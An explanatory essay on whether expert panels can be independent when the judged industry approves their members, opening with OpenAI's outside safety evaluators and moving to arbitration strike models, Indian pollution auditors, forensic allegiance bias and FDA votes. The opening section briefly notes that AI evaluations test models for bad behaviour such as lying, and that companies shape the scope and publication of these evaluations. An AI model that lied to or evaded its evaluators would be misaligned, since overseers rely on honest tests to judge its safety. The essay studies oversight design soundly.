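# Can an expert panel be independent when the industry it judges approves its members?

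## What it means for an industry to approve a panel's members

In November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, named four outside organisations to assess the safety of its AI models. The American magazine Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI could approve each member of the assessment teams.

In such an assessment, known in the field as an evaluation, an evaluator typically gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone hack a company. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the company's own safety procedures. If the results are worrying, the company may make the model refuse certain requests or postpone its release. AI companies run these tests themselves and also bring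 in outsiders. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* names government institutes in the US and the UK and two independent labs, METR and Apollo Research. The methods are far from settled. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR it is hard to know whether a result holds outside the test's particular settings. The choice of evaluator matters because a good deal is left to the evaluator's judgement.

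Parties had a say in who judged them long before AI. When a government, a court or a company faces a technical question, such as whether a chemical causes cancer or an implant makes people ill, it often asks a panel, a small group of experts who weigh the evidence and report a finding. Sometimes the industry that makes the product gets some power over who sits on the panel. That puts in doubt whether anyone has reason to believe the finding and whether anyone has to act on it.

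### Forms of approval

"Industry approval" here covers any power of the judged industry over a panel's membership. From the weakest form to the strongest:

- Being consulted. The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, post the names of a proposed committee for public comment, and a manufacturer can comment like anyone else.
- Nominating. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks industry groups to put forward candidates for the non-voting industry seat on its advisory committees.
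- Objecting for cause, which means giving a reason why a candidate should not serve and letting someone else rule on it. A company in a commercial arbitration can point to an arbitrator's financial tie to the other side, and the body that runs the arbitration decides.
- Striking, which means removing a candidate without giving a reason. In 1962 the US Surgeon General let the tobacco industry, among others, strike names from the list for his committee on smoking.
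- Joint appointment, where nobody sits without the agreement of both the industry and a party with opposed interests. The chemical company DuPont and the people suing it over their drinking water chose three epidemiologists this way under a settlement of 2005.
- Sole choice. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, announced in September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it from the inside, as NPR reported.

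The list ranks arrangements by how much power the industry has over who sits on the panel, which is a poor guide to how lopsided the panel will be. Joint appointment gives a company more control than a right to strike names, since every member needs the company's consent, but the company's opponent has the same control. A right to strike that only the company holds is weaker but may make the panel more lopsided. The effect of an approval power therefore depends partly on whether it is one-sided, meaning that no opposed party holds the same power. It also depends on how many names the company can strike. Striking two names from a list of 150 changes very little, whereas an unlimited right to strike is a veto over everybody.

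Real agreements don't always fit one heading. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, one of the four assessors, states that OpenAI must "review and approve" the staff who will work inside the company and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This power resembles objection for cause because it comes with stated grounds, but in practice it is closer to a strike because the terms name nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation who could overrule a refusal.

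### Selection is one part of independence

Choosing the members is only one way to influence a panel. Others are paying it, framing its question, and controlling what evidence it sees and what the public gets to read. Members may also hope that whoever chose them will do so again. A panel can depend on the industry in some of these ways and not in others.

A city that wants to know whether a solvent is harmful could draw five toxicologists by lot from a university roster, pay them out of taxes and promise never to convene them again. The manufacturer would then have no influence over their selection, pay or reappointment. But it might own the only exposure records and agree to release only the files on people who worked with the solvent for less than a year, on condition that the panel considers only short exposures and lets company lawyers cut trade secrets from the report. The five toxicologists,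 who have no tie to the manufacturer, could then truthfully report that they found no harm. A reader who checks only how they were appointed will assume that the finding applies to the solvent in general, although it covers only exposures of less than a year.

AI evaluations are similarly uneven, for example in who decides their scope. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments OpenAI had run to find out whether a malicious actor could retrain one of its models, gpt-oss-120b, to be dangerous. OpenAI supplied the guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to give OpenAI its public post for "review and approval". The next year OpenAI went further and published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors in general to work to, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors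 should test*). A company can have good reasons for wanting that time, since publicizing an unfixed weakness is dangerous, but it is still setting some of the terms on which it is judged.

A company can give evaluators broad access and still restrict what they publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works towards an answer). The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Evaluators may also get little time to use their access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model but got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20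 business days or more.

METR says that, apart from free use of AI products, it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it adds that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with those companies. An evaluator whose next project depends on the company granting access again is in the position of a panel member hoping for reappointment, even if the company never pays it.

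### Credible to whom

A finding is accurate if it matches the facts. It is credible to the degree that a given audience has reason to believe it. A finding can have one of these qualities without the other, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an observer thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or harmful. A neutral panel calls a safe product safe 90% of the time and a harmful one safe 10% of the time. A panel that the manufacturer picked calls a safe product safe 98% of the time, but it also calls a harmful one safe 80% of the time. Because the starting odds are even, the chance that a product is harmful after a panel calls it safe is the rate at which that panel clears harmful products, divided by the sum of the rates at which it clears harmful and safe ones. That chance is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90), or 10%, for the neutral panel and 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98), or about 45%, for the manufacturer's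 panel.

| | Chance of harm after "safe" | Chance of harm after "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral panel | 10% | 90% |
| Manufacturer's panel | 45% | 91% |

(The figures are invented.) If the product is safe, the manufacturer's panel is more likely than the neutral one to get it right. But its verdict of "safe" lowers an observer's estimate of the chance of harm only from 50% to 45%, because the panel would probably have cleared a harmful product too. A verdict of "harmful" from the same panel counts for as much as one from the neutral panel. Industry approval of a panel's members therefore damages the credibility of reassuring findings far more than that of alarming ones.

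What an industry's approval of a panel means depends on what the audience knows and fears. A manufacturer may distrust any panel it had no hand in choosing, and will find it awkward to reject one whose members it accepted. Its critics look at who had the power to keep people off the panel. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation of OpenAI would not leave OpenAI with the final say on much of what the investigators examine. A regulator has to defend its decisions against challenges from both the manufacturer and its critics, so it needs a sound record of how the members were chosen, what conflicts they declared, and what evidence they had. Before letting a jury hear an expert, a US federal judge asks whether the expert is qualified and the method reliable, and leaves much of the argument about bias to cross-examination.

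Letting an industry reject candidates can make a panel more credible to the industry but less credible to the industry's critics. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whose distrust would do more damage. An agency that fears years of litigation from manufacturers may reasonably care most about their acceptance. If the panel is meant to reassure a suspicious public, giving only the industry a say over its members nearly defeats that purpose.

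### Advisory and binding findings

A finding can also matter even if nobody believes it, if someone has to obey it. A finding is binding if a contract, statute or court order requires someone to act on it or forbids them to dispute it. It is advisory if the decision-maker may lawfully set it aside.

Most panels are advisory. In the US, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits federal advisory committees to giving advice unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, so agencies can usually reject their advice. The FDA did so in 2021 when it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its own advisory committee had voted by a wide margin that the evidence for it was inadequate. The review of gpt-oss-120b was also advisory. METR produced 17 recommendations for OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group, who could choose whether to adopt them.

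A panel's findings are binding only if something outside the panel, such as a contract, a statute or a court, makes them so. DuPont agreed in its settlement not to dispute certain findings of the three epidemiologists. Under the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, a patient whose insurer refuses a treatment on medical grounds can appeal to an outside reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. A US federal judge may appoint a special master, an outsider who investigates questions of fact, and the master's findings are final if the parties agree and the judge consents.

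A company that has promised to accept a panel's findings has more to fear from a hostile expert than one that can ignore them, so it has more reason to care who is on the panel. Making the findings binding doesn't make them more likely to be true. An insurer bound by a medical review must pay even if the reviewer got the medicine wrong.

### Why anyone grants approval, and what is wrong with it

Despite these concerns, one reason to give the industry a say in who sits on the panel is that it holds the data. Nobody outside an AI company can study its unreleased models without the company's permission, and the same goes for a manufacturer's unpublished safety tests. If a company refuses to deal with a panel, the panel may have no evidence to examine, however impartial its members are.

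The industry also employs or funds many of the people who understand the product. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the AI evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has also worked on nuclear safety, said in the same report that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Barring everyone with ties to the industry might leave very few people who could do the work. That is a reason to tolerate ties, but it doesn't show that the company should decide which ties to accept.

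An industry that never accepted a panel can attack its members as biased for years afterwards. Getting the industry's approval beforehand removes much of the basis for that attack. This seems the best of the three reasons for seeking approval, because the public gets something in return for what it gives up. How much it gets depends on what the industry has promised. A company that approves the members and agrees to be bound by their findings gives up much more for its influence than one that approves an advisory panel it can ignore.

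Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over their evaluators. If he is right, approval is a condition that the company sets and the evaluator can only accept or refuse.

The objection to letting an industry approve a panel's members is that it will remove whoever is likely to find against it. This can happen without bribery or dishonest experts. Suppose nine toxicologists have read the same studies and agree that a chemical raises the risk of some disease by 40%. Five of them think an increase of 30% is enough to call a chemical harmful, while the other four want to see the risk double. The panel would find harm by five votes to four. If the manufacturer strikes two of the five, the remaining seven will clear the chemical by four votes to three, though each of them votes honestly.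 Because the manufacturer doesn't have to give reasons for a strike, nothing in the record will show what happened.

The manufacturer does have to know which two experts to strike. Often it will, because experts who have worked on a hazard have usually published their views on it. The strikes therefore tend to remove people who know the subject well. But if the people who say the chemical made them ill also get two strikes, and use them on two of the four sceptics, the remaining five toxicologists find harm by three votes to two, as the original nine would have done by majority.

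## What theory predicts when one side can veto experts

The nine toxicologists divided five to four, so striking two of the majority could reverse their verdict. Two strikes might not change the verdict of a list that was less evenly divided.

### How far strikes move a panel

Suppose an agency lists fifteen candidates who differ in how much evidence they need before calling a product harmful. Number 1 is the most lenient towards the product and number 15 the strictest, so the average number is 8. If the industry strikes the five strictest, the average of the remaining ten falls to 5.5. If an opponent also strikes the five most lenient, only numbers 6 to 10 remain and the average returns to 8. These five also think more alike than the original fifteen, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 1.4 instead of 4.3.

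Panels often decide by majority, which can magnify the drop from 8 to 5.5. Suppose the evidence would convince every expert numbered 8 or higher that there is harm, and nobody below, and the agency draws a panel of three by lot. On the full list, eight of the fifteen experts would find harm, and a panel of three has a majority for harm 55% of the time. After the industry's strikes, only three of the remaining ten would find harm, and the chance of a majority falls to 18%. After strikes by both sides, three of the remaining five would find harm, and the chance is 70%.

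So strikes by both sides make the panel more likely to vote as the middle of the list would, which is an improvement only if the middle is right. Suppose instead that the evidence convinces only the five strictest candidates and they are right, perhaps because nobody else on the list has worked on the product. A lottery on the full list would give them a majority on 24% of panels, but once the industry has struck all five, the opponent's strikes can't bring them back. An opponent in that position would do better to bargain for fewer strikes on both sides than for strikes of its own.

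### When the industry has to guess

The industry rarely knows exactly how strict each candidate is. It guesses from their publications, employers and past testimony. Suppose that strictness follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, that the guesses are also normal, and that the correlation between guess and truth is ρ. A ρ of 0 means the guesses are worthless and a ρ of 1 means they are perfect. If the industry strikes the fraction q of the list that it believes to be strictest, the average strictness of the remaining candidates falls by

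ρσφ(z) / (1 − q), where Φ(z) = 1 − q.

Here Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. Striking the candidates with the highest guesses lowers the average guess among those who remain by φ(z)/(1 − q) standard deviations. The guesses only partly match true strictness, so average true strictness falls by ρ times as much.

If the industry strikes a third of the list, z is 0.43 and the shift is about 0.55ρσ. The shift is then 0.44σ if the industry knows the candidates well (ρ = 0.8) and 0.11σ if it hardly knows them (ρ = 0.2). On a list of 150, like the one for the Surgeon General's committee on smoking, two strikes move the average by less than 0.04σ even if the industry knows every candidate perfectly.

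An agency can therefore weaken a veto without abolishing it by listing people who have taken no public position on the product, though they may know less about it. The industry will still have some basis for guessing their views, since a candidate's profession can be a clue. In *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration*, Bloom and Cavanagh (1987) summarise their analysis of how unions and employers ranked arbitrators, the outsiders who settle a dispute when the two sides can't. Employers favoured economists and unions opposed them. A union could use that clue even against an economist who had never ruled on a wage claim.

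Giving an opponent the same number of strikes doesn't help much if the opponent knows less. If each side strikes a third of the list, ρ is 0.8 for the industry and 0.2 for its opponent, and their errors are unrelated, the average still falls by about 0.36σ, compared with 0.44σ if the opponent had no strikes. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, infer that securities firms have this kind of advantage over their customers.

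### What the hope of reappointment does

A veto can also change what experts say without removing any of them. Economists have studied this mostly in labour arbitration, where an arbitrator sets the wages that a union and an employer could not agree on. Arbitrators want more work, and either side can keep them from getting it. Orley Ashenfelter set out a consequence of this in *Arbitrator Behavior* (1987), and Benson explains it in *Arbitration* (1999), a survey of the economic research: arbitrators who compete for business have reason to become expert, avoid bias and rule much as earlier arbitrators did. They become statistically "exchangeable", meaning that any of them would be expected to make roughly the same award. The argument requires both sides to have a veto and the same information about the arbitrators.

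Benson finds support in an earlier study by Bloom and Cavanagh of 75 disputes over public employees in New Jersey. In each dispute the union and the employer received seven names from a pool of 70, and each side vetoed three and ranked the other four. Each side gave poor rankings to arbitrators who had tended to favour the other. But an arbitrator's record, experience and training made only a small difference to the rankings, and the parties seemed to have little preference among many candidates. This fits the idea that the arbitrators had become much alike, but it would also fit if whoever assembled the pool had left out the unusual ones.

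But arbitration theory predicts similar awards even if no arbitrator is trying to avoid a veto, as Marburger (1994) notes in *Is Exchangeable Arbitrator Behavior Necessarily Deliberate?* Arbitrators could, for example, read the same facts in the same way. Max Bazerman and Henry Farber gave 64 working arbitrators 25 simulated wage cases and found, according to Benson, that the facts influenced their awards more than the two sides' offers did. Removing one side's veto should shift awards towards the other side if arbitrators were guarding against vetoes, but not if they were only following the facts.

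A simple model shows how large the drift could be. Suppose an expert's finding is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on her honest opinion and 20% on whatever finding would get her chosen again. Her honest opinion is 10 on the scale from 1 to 15. If two opposed sides both have a say in her next appointment, the safest finding is around 8, the middle of the scale, and she reports 9.6. If only the industry has a say and it wants a 1, she reports 8.2. Everyone else who wants to be reappointed shifts in the same way, so choosing a different member from the same list doesn't solve the problem.

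Giving both sides a veto in the current case doesn't prevent this drift. A worker with a single claim can veto an arbitrator today but can't offer that arbitrator work next year, while a large employer can do both. The pressure on the arbitrator balances only if both sides will be choosing arbitrators again, or if someone who will, such as a union, acts for the side that won't.

Experts can still judge inaccurately when they face equal pressure from both sides. An arbitrator who has just ruled for three employers in a row may be tempted to rule for the next union, whatever the merits of the case, so that her record looks balanced.

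### Strategic striking

So far both sides have struck the people they like least, but sometimes they can do better by striking someone they like. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, studied this problem in veto-rank, a procedure many arbitration agencies use. Both sides receive the same list, with an odd number of names. Without seeing the other's choices, each side vetoes just under half of the names and ranks the rest. The job goes to the remaining candidate with the best combined rank, and a lottery settles ties.

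If both sides are honest, this works well. No other candidate would suit both of them better, and neither side gets anyone from below the middle of its own ranking. But a side can sometimes do better by being dishonest. Suppose there are five candidates. The industry prefers A, then B, C, D and E. Its critics prefer B, then A, C, D and E. If both were honest, they would veto D and E, and a lottery would choose between A and B. The industry can do better by vetoing B instead of D, so that A gets the job. The critics can likewise veto A. If both sides do this, the job goes to C, even though both would have preferred either A or B.

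De Clippel and colleagues proved that no procedure in which both sides choose at the same time guarantees both good properties in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone. They propose having the sides move in turn. In "shortlisting", one side picks just over half of the names and the other chooses the winner from those. In the example, if the industry moves first, it offers A, D and E, and the critics choose A. If the critics move first, B wins. A coin toss can decide who goes first.

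They then tested both procedures on 158 students at New York University, 70 using veto-rank and 88 using shortlisting. The students played 40 rounds, changing partners each time, and chose among five options worth between nothing and a dollar to each player. The experimenters varied how far the two players' interests conflicted. In the results below, a "poor" outcome lacked at least one of the two good properties.

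| Preferences of the two players | Honest play, veto-rank | Poor outcomes, veto-rank | Poor outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed throughout | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed over the top two only | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over the top three, with an obvious compromise | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed across the list | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in every case, though the difference in the third was not statistically significant. In that case, some students who moved first offered their own favourite alongside two options that were bad for both players. Some of their partners chose a bad option even though this left them worse off too, apparently to punish them for ignoring the compromise. Inexperience accounts for much of the 27% in the top row, since the figure was 41% among students who faced those preferences at the start of a session and 11% among those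 who faced them at the end. In the other rows, practice did not improve the veto-rank outcomes.

It is less clear whether professionals strike strategically. Bloom and Cavanagh found no sign of it in the New Jersey rankings. De Clippel and colleagues object to the test's assumption that a strategic party would still rank its true favourite first, since doing so is pointless if the other side is sure to veto that person. They also looked at 249 occasions on which a New Jersey employer met the same two arbitrators in two separate cases and neither arbitrator had been chosen for any case in between. In about a third of them, the employer reversed its ranking of the two. This is some evidence of strategic ranking, but an employer might also change its mind because the second case called for different skills.

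The predictions for an industry and its critics depend mainly on how much the two sides agree on. If they care only about strictness and want opposite things, honest striking is an equilibrium and the choice of procedure hardly matters. Suppose they must choose one of the same fifteen candidates. Under veto-rank, each side vetoes the seven people it likes least, leaving number 8. Number 8 also remains if the sides take turns striking names until one is left. If the industry shortlists numbers 1 to 8, the critics choose number 8. But if both sides also value competence, they share some favourites, and strategic vetoes can remove the best people on the list.

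An industry that holds the only veto has no need of such tactics. It can simply strike the strictest candidates.

### When a finding of harm persuades more

An industry's veto over panel members makes a reassuring finding less credible, but may make an alarming one more so. In a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek biased advice, even if it is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no appeal of its own. Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. When an adviser who usually favours a policy opposes it, a leader learns something they could not learn from a neutral adviser's objection.

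The likelihood ratio measures how strong such a warning is. It is the chance that a panel finds harm when the product is harmful, divided by the chance that it does so when the product is safe. Multiplying the odds of harm before the finding by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. For example, a neutral panel might find harm with probability 0.8 when the product is harmful and 0.1 when it is safe, a ratio of 8. A panel tilted towards the industry might find harm with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, a ratio of 25. The last two columns of this table assume even odds of harm before the finding.

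| Panel | Finds harm if harmful | Finds harm if safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm after "harmful" | Chance of harm after "no harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% | 18% |
| Tilted, fewer false alarms | 50% | 2% | 25 | 96% | 34% |
| Tilted, same false alarms | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% | 36% |

(The figures are invented.)

In the second row, a finding of harm is more convincing from the tilted panel than from the neutral one. The tilted panel's figures are roughly those of a panel that reads the evidence equally well but requires more of it before finding harm. If the evidence for safe and harmful products follows two bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until the panel catches 50% of harmful products instead of 80% also cuts false alarms from 10% to just under 2%.

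The third row shows how the advantage can disappear. This panel misses as much harm as the one above it but raises as many false alarms as the neutral panel, so its finding of harm is weaker evidence than the neutral panel's. That could happen if the industry struck the people who knew how to detect the harm and left others who were less able but no more cautious. Real strikes tend to remove people who know the subject well, so they may make the panel both require stronger evidence of harm and become worse at detecting it. Without knowing which effect is larger, an observer can't assume that a finding against the industry deserves extra weight.

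Where the tilt does reduce false alarms, it makes a finding of harm more persuasive, which can change a regulator's decision. For example, a regulator might think there is a 10% chance of harm and act only if harm is more likely than not. A finding of harm from the neutral panel raises that estimate to 47%, so the regulator does nothing whichever way that panel rules. The same finding from the tilted panel in the second row raises it to 74%, and the regulator acts. Someone who leans towards approval may therefore have good reason to consult people who lean the same way.

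The tilted panel, however, finds harm in only half of the harmful products. If half of all products were harmful, a person who believed every verdict would be wrong 26% of the time with the tilted panel and 15% with the neutral one.

These calculations treat a panel's error rates as fixed, but biased experts may also choose their words to get the result they want. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the better-informed adviser.

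### What the results assume

The strike formula assumes that the agency writes its list without thinking about strikes, then draws the panel at random from the names that remain. But an agency that expects to lose its five strictest candidates can list more strict people. It can also choose among the survivors. Numbers 8, 9 and 10 remain after the industry's strikes, so an agency free to choose could seat those three and get a unanimous finding of harm. A veto helps an industry most when the agency draws by lot, shares the industry's preferences or is afraid to provoke it.

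Ashenfelter assumes that experts expect to be available for another appointment and that the parties can see the experts' past rulings. Members of a panel that will meet only once avoid most of this pressure, though they may still hope for consulting work.

De Clippel and colleagues assume that each side knows how the other ranks the candidates. That is reasonable for a union and an employer who have dealt with each other for years, but less so for a company facing members of the public it has never met. Their theory also concerns the choice of a single arbitrator. On a panel, a side might prefer one determined ally to several moderates, because an ally can write a dissent.

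An audience can use the likelihood ratios only if it knows roughly how tilted the panel is. Someone who mistakes the tilted panel in the table's second row for a neutral one will estimate the chance of harm after a clean verdict at 18%, when it is 34%.

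## Measured effects of letting an interested party choose the expert

An interested party can bias a finding by picking experts who already favor its side, which researchers call a selection effect. Experts may also start to favor that side once they know who picked them, which researchers call allegiance or affiliation. The two effects need different remedies. Not telling experts who picked them might prevent allegiance, but it does nothing about selection.

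### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. An audit firm can work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and can lose its licence for filing false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant costs about 40,000. Presumably some auditors were skipping measurements.

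For two years, the researchers worked with the pollution board to assign auditors by lot to about half of 473 plants, picked at random, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees for each plant from a common pool. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'.

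The other plants kept choosing their own auditors, and late in the second year the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of them. The auditors had reported 7% of the plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% at plants where the researchers had assigned the auditors, a difference of roughly 80%.

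About six months after the last audit, plants with assigned auditors also had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower, on average, than plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.14 if the top 0.5% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

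Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. So the factories had not simply been hiring the dishonest firms. Firms that told the truth under one arrangement shaded it under the other. (Measured against the colleges' readings, the difference within firms points the same way but is too imprecise to rule out chance.)

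Duflo and colleagues changed the method of selection, the source and level of pay, and the risk of getting caught all at once, and they had too few plants to test each change separately. Their results therefore don't prove that the judged party should never choose its judge. The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. For example, an auditor assigned by lot but paid less than the cost of the work would still cut corners.

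Selection may have been only part of the cause. Assigned auditors' pollution readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had their work rechecked also reported more accurately, even at plants that had hired them. The second finding is tentative, but it suggests that checking an expert's work can partly make up for letting the judged party choose the expert.

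It is doubtful how far the result applies to a scientific panel. A factory that hires its auditor makes the choice alone, which is the strongest form of approval. The auditor also reports a quantity that someone else can measure again two weeks later. A toxicologist who finds the evidence against a chemical insufficient is making a judgement that may be impossible to recheck. Fabrication is much less likely on such a panel, but rechecks would also do less to deter subtler bias.

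### Experts who know which side chose them

In a criminal trial, the prosecution's psychologist often rates the defendant as more dangerous than the defence's psychologist does. Selection alone might explain the difference, since lawyers look for experts who are likely to help them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out. Trial records therefore can't show whether being hired by one side changes an expert's judgement.

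Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files, and deceived them into believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. All of them read the same four files, according to Big Think. The experts scored each offender on a psychopathy checklist and on the Static-99R, a test that predicts whether a sex offender will reoffend. The scores tended to favour whichever side the expert believed had hired them. No lawyer had picked these experts for their views, so selection can't explain the difference.

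Both instruments are standard in forensic work. A panel weighing a whole literature has more discretion than someone filling in a checklist, so allegiance could affect its result more.

The experts had trouble seeing the bias in themselves. Murrie told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that if you asked participants who was most vulnerable to allegiance, they typically named people in the opposite kind of job. An expert can accurately declare a consulting fee, but a promise to be impartial is less reliable from someone who sincerely believes that only other people are biased.

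Arbitrators show a similar tendency. In international arbitration, each side often appoints a member of the tribunal. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) ran survey experiments with arbitration professionals around the world. They described a case and told participants, at random, either that one of the parties had appointed them or that the appointment was blind, meaning they didn't know who had chosen them. Those who knew tended to favour the party that had appointed them. Puig wrote on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog that people often confuse selection with affiliation, and that blind appointment directly addresses only affiliation. It can keep arbitrators from favouring their appointer, but the appointer can still pick someone sympathetic.

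Murrie's participants believed they were working for a real client, while Puig and Strezhnev's were answering a survey about an imaginary case. But arbitrators are supposed to be neutral even when one side appoints them, so their position is more like a panel member's.

In both experiments, one side chose the expert. When an industry instead strikes two names from a list of fifteen, the remaining thirteen owe their place mostly to the agency that listed them, and they may feel no loyalty to a company that merely failed to object. Under joint appointment, both sides would have accepted each member, and any loyalty this creates might cancel out. Neither experiment tested these arrangements. An agency worried about allegiance could still avoid telling members who struck whom, or whether anyone struck a name at all.

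### Whether readers discount an industry's findings

The closest experiments on whether people trust an industry-approved panel concern doctors reading about drug trials.

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 internists (specialists in adult medicine) summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied at random in the trial's rigor and in what they disclosed about its funding. The doctors could tell a good trial from a poor one. But whatever the trial's quality, they thought it less rigorous and were less willing to believe it or act on it when a drug company had paid for it. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, according to a summary by NEJM, the medical journal that published the study.

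NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosure. People who know what an experiment is about may give the answer they think they should.

Two later experiments kept their purpose hidden, and neither found the effect. In one, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues took 75 real trials funded by drug companies, all with favourable results, and removed the names of the drugs. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one summary. A third of the summaries didn't mention funding, a third named the company that had paid, and the rest also listed the researchers' financial ties. Compared with summaries that didn't mention funding, the doctors' confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher when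 the company was named and 0.4 points lower when the ties were listed too. Either difference could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was big enough to detect only a large effect, and the data are consistent with full disclosure lowering confidence by up to 1.3 points.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked Dutch psychiatrists to judge a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic, and 395 completed the survey. Those who read that a drug company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.76 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet when asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence a study's results, the psychiatrists rated their agreement at 8 out of 10 on average.

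Tijdink and colleagues also varied the result. In some versions the new drug beat an older one, and in others it was only as good and had important side effects. The psychiatrists trusted favorable results less, rating them 4.29 against 5.10 for unfavorable ones, and they did so to the same extent whether or not a company had paid. Readers who reasoned like the observer in the earlier example of a manufacturer's panel would have shown a larger difference when a company had paid, because they would have discounted its favorable results and accepted its unfavorable ones.

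One explanation for the conflicting results is that people know industry money can bias research but apply that knowledge only when something reminds them of it. The doctors in Kesselheim's study had been told what it was about, and each read about several trials, so differences in funding stood out. The French and Dutch doctors read a single summary with a line about funding at the bottom. If this explanation is right, many people who come across a panel's finding in passing won't discount it, even if they would agree in general that industries pick friendly experts. Once critics publicise how the industry approved the members, readers would be reminded of the possible bias, more as Kesselheim's doctors were.

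But these experiments are about money, and an industry can approve a panel without paying for it. Doctors also have more practice than most people at judging research. Nobody can tell from these studies how a community near a chemical plant would react to learning that the plant's owner had struck two names from a list of candidates.

### Votes on FDA advisory committees

Many members of the FDA's advisory committees have financial ties to drug companies. But a company whose drug is under review doesn't choose the voting members, so the committees' records are evidence about financial ties rather than about letting industry approve a panel's members. The records do show what experts decided about real drugs.

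Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. The researchers could compare conflicts with votes for 76 meetings about specific drugs, and committees with more conflicted members were no more likely to favour the drug. They also compared individuals on the same committee, leaving out unanimous votes.

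| Member's financial tie | Meetings compared | Chance of voting for the drug, relative to members without such a tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

The middle row is odd, since someone with money in a rival company might be expected to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any tie to industry may be a sign of a favourable attitude towards it. If so, the money may not have changed anybody's vote, because people who already like drug companies may be more likely to work with them. The top row covers too few meetings to show much. Its range is compatible with members who had ties to the maker being anywhere from much less likely to nearly 40% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug.

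The researchers say the figure of 1.10 means that each member with a conflict made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug. This goes beyond what they measured, which was how individual members voted.

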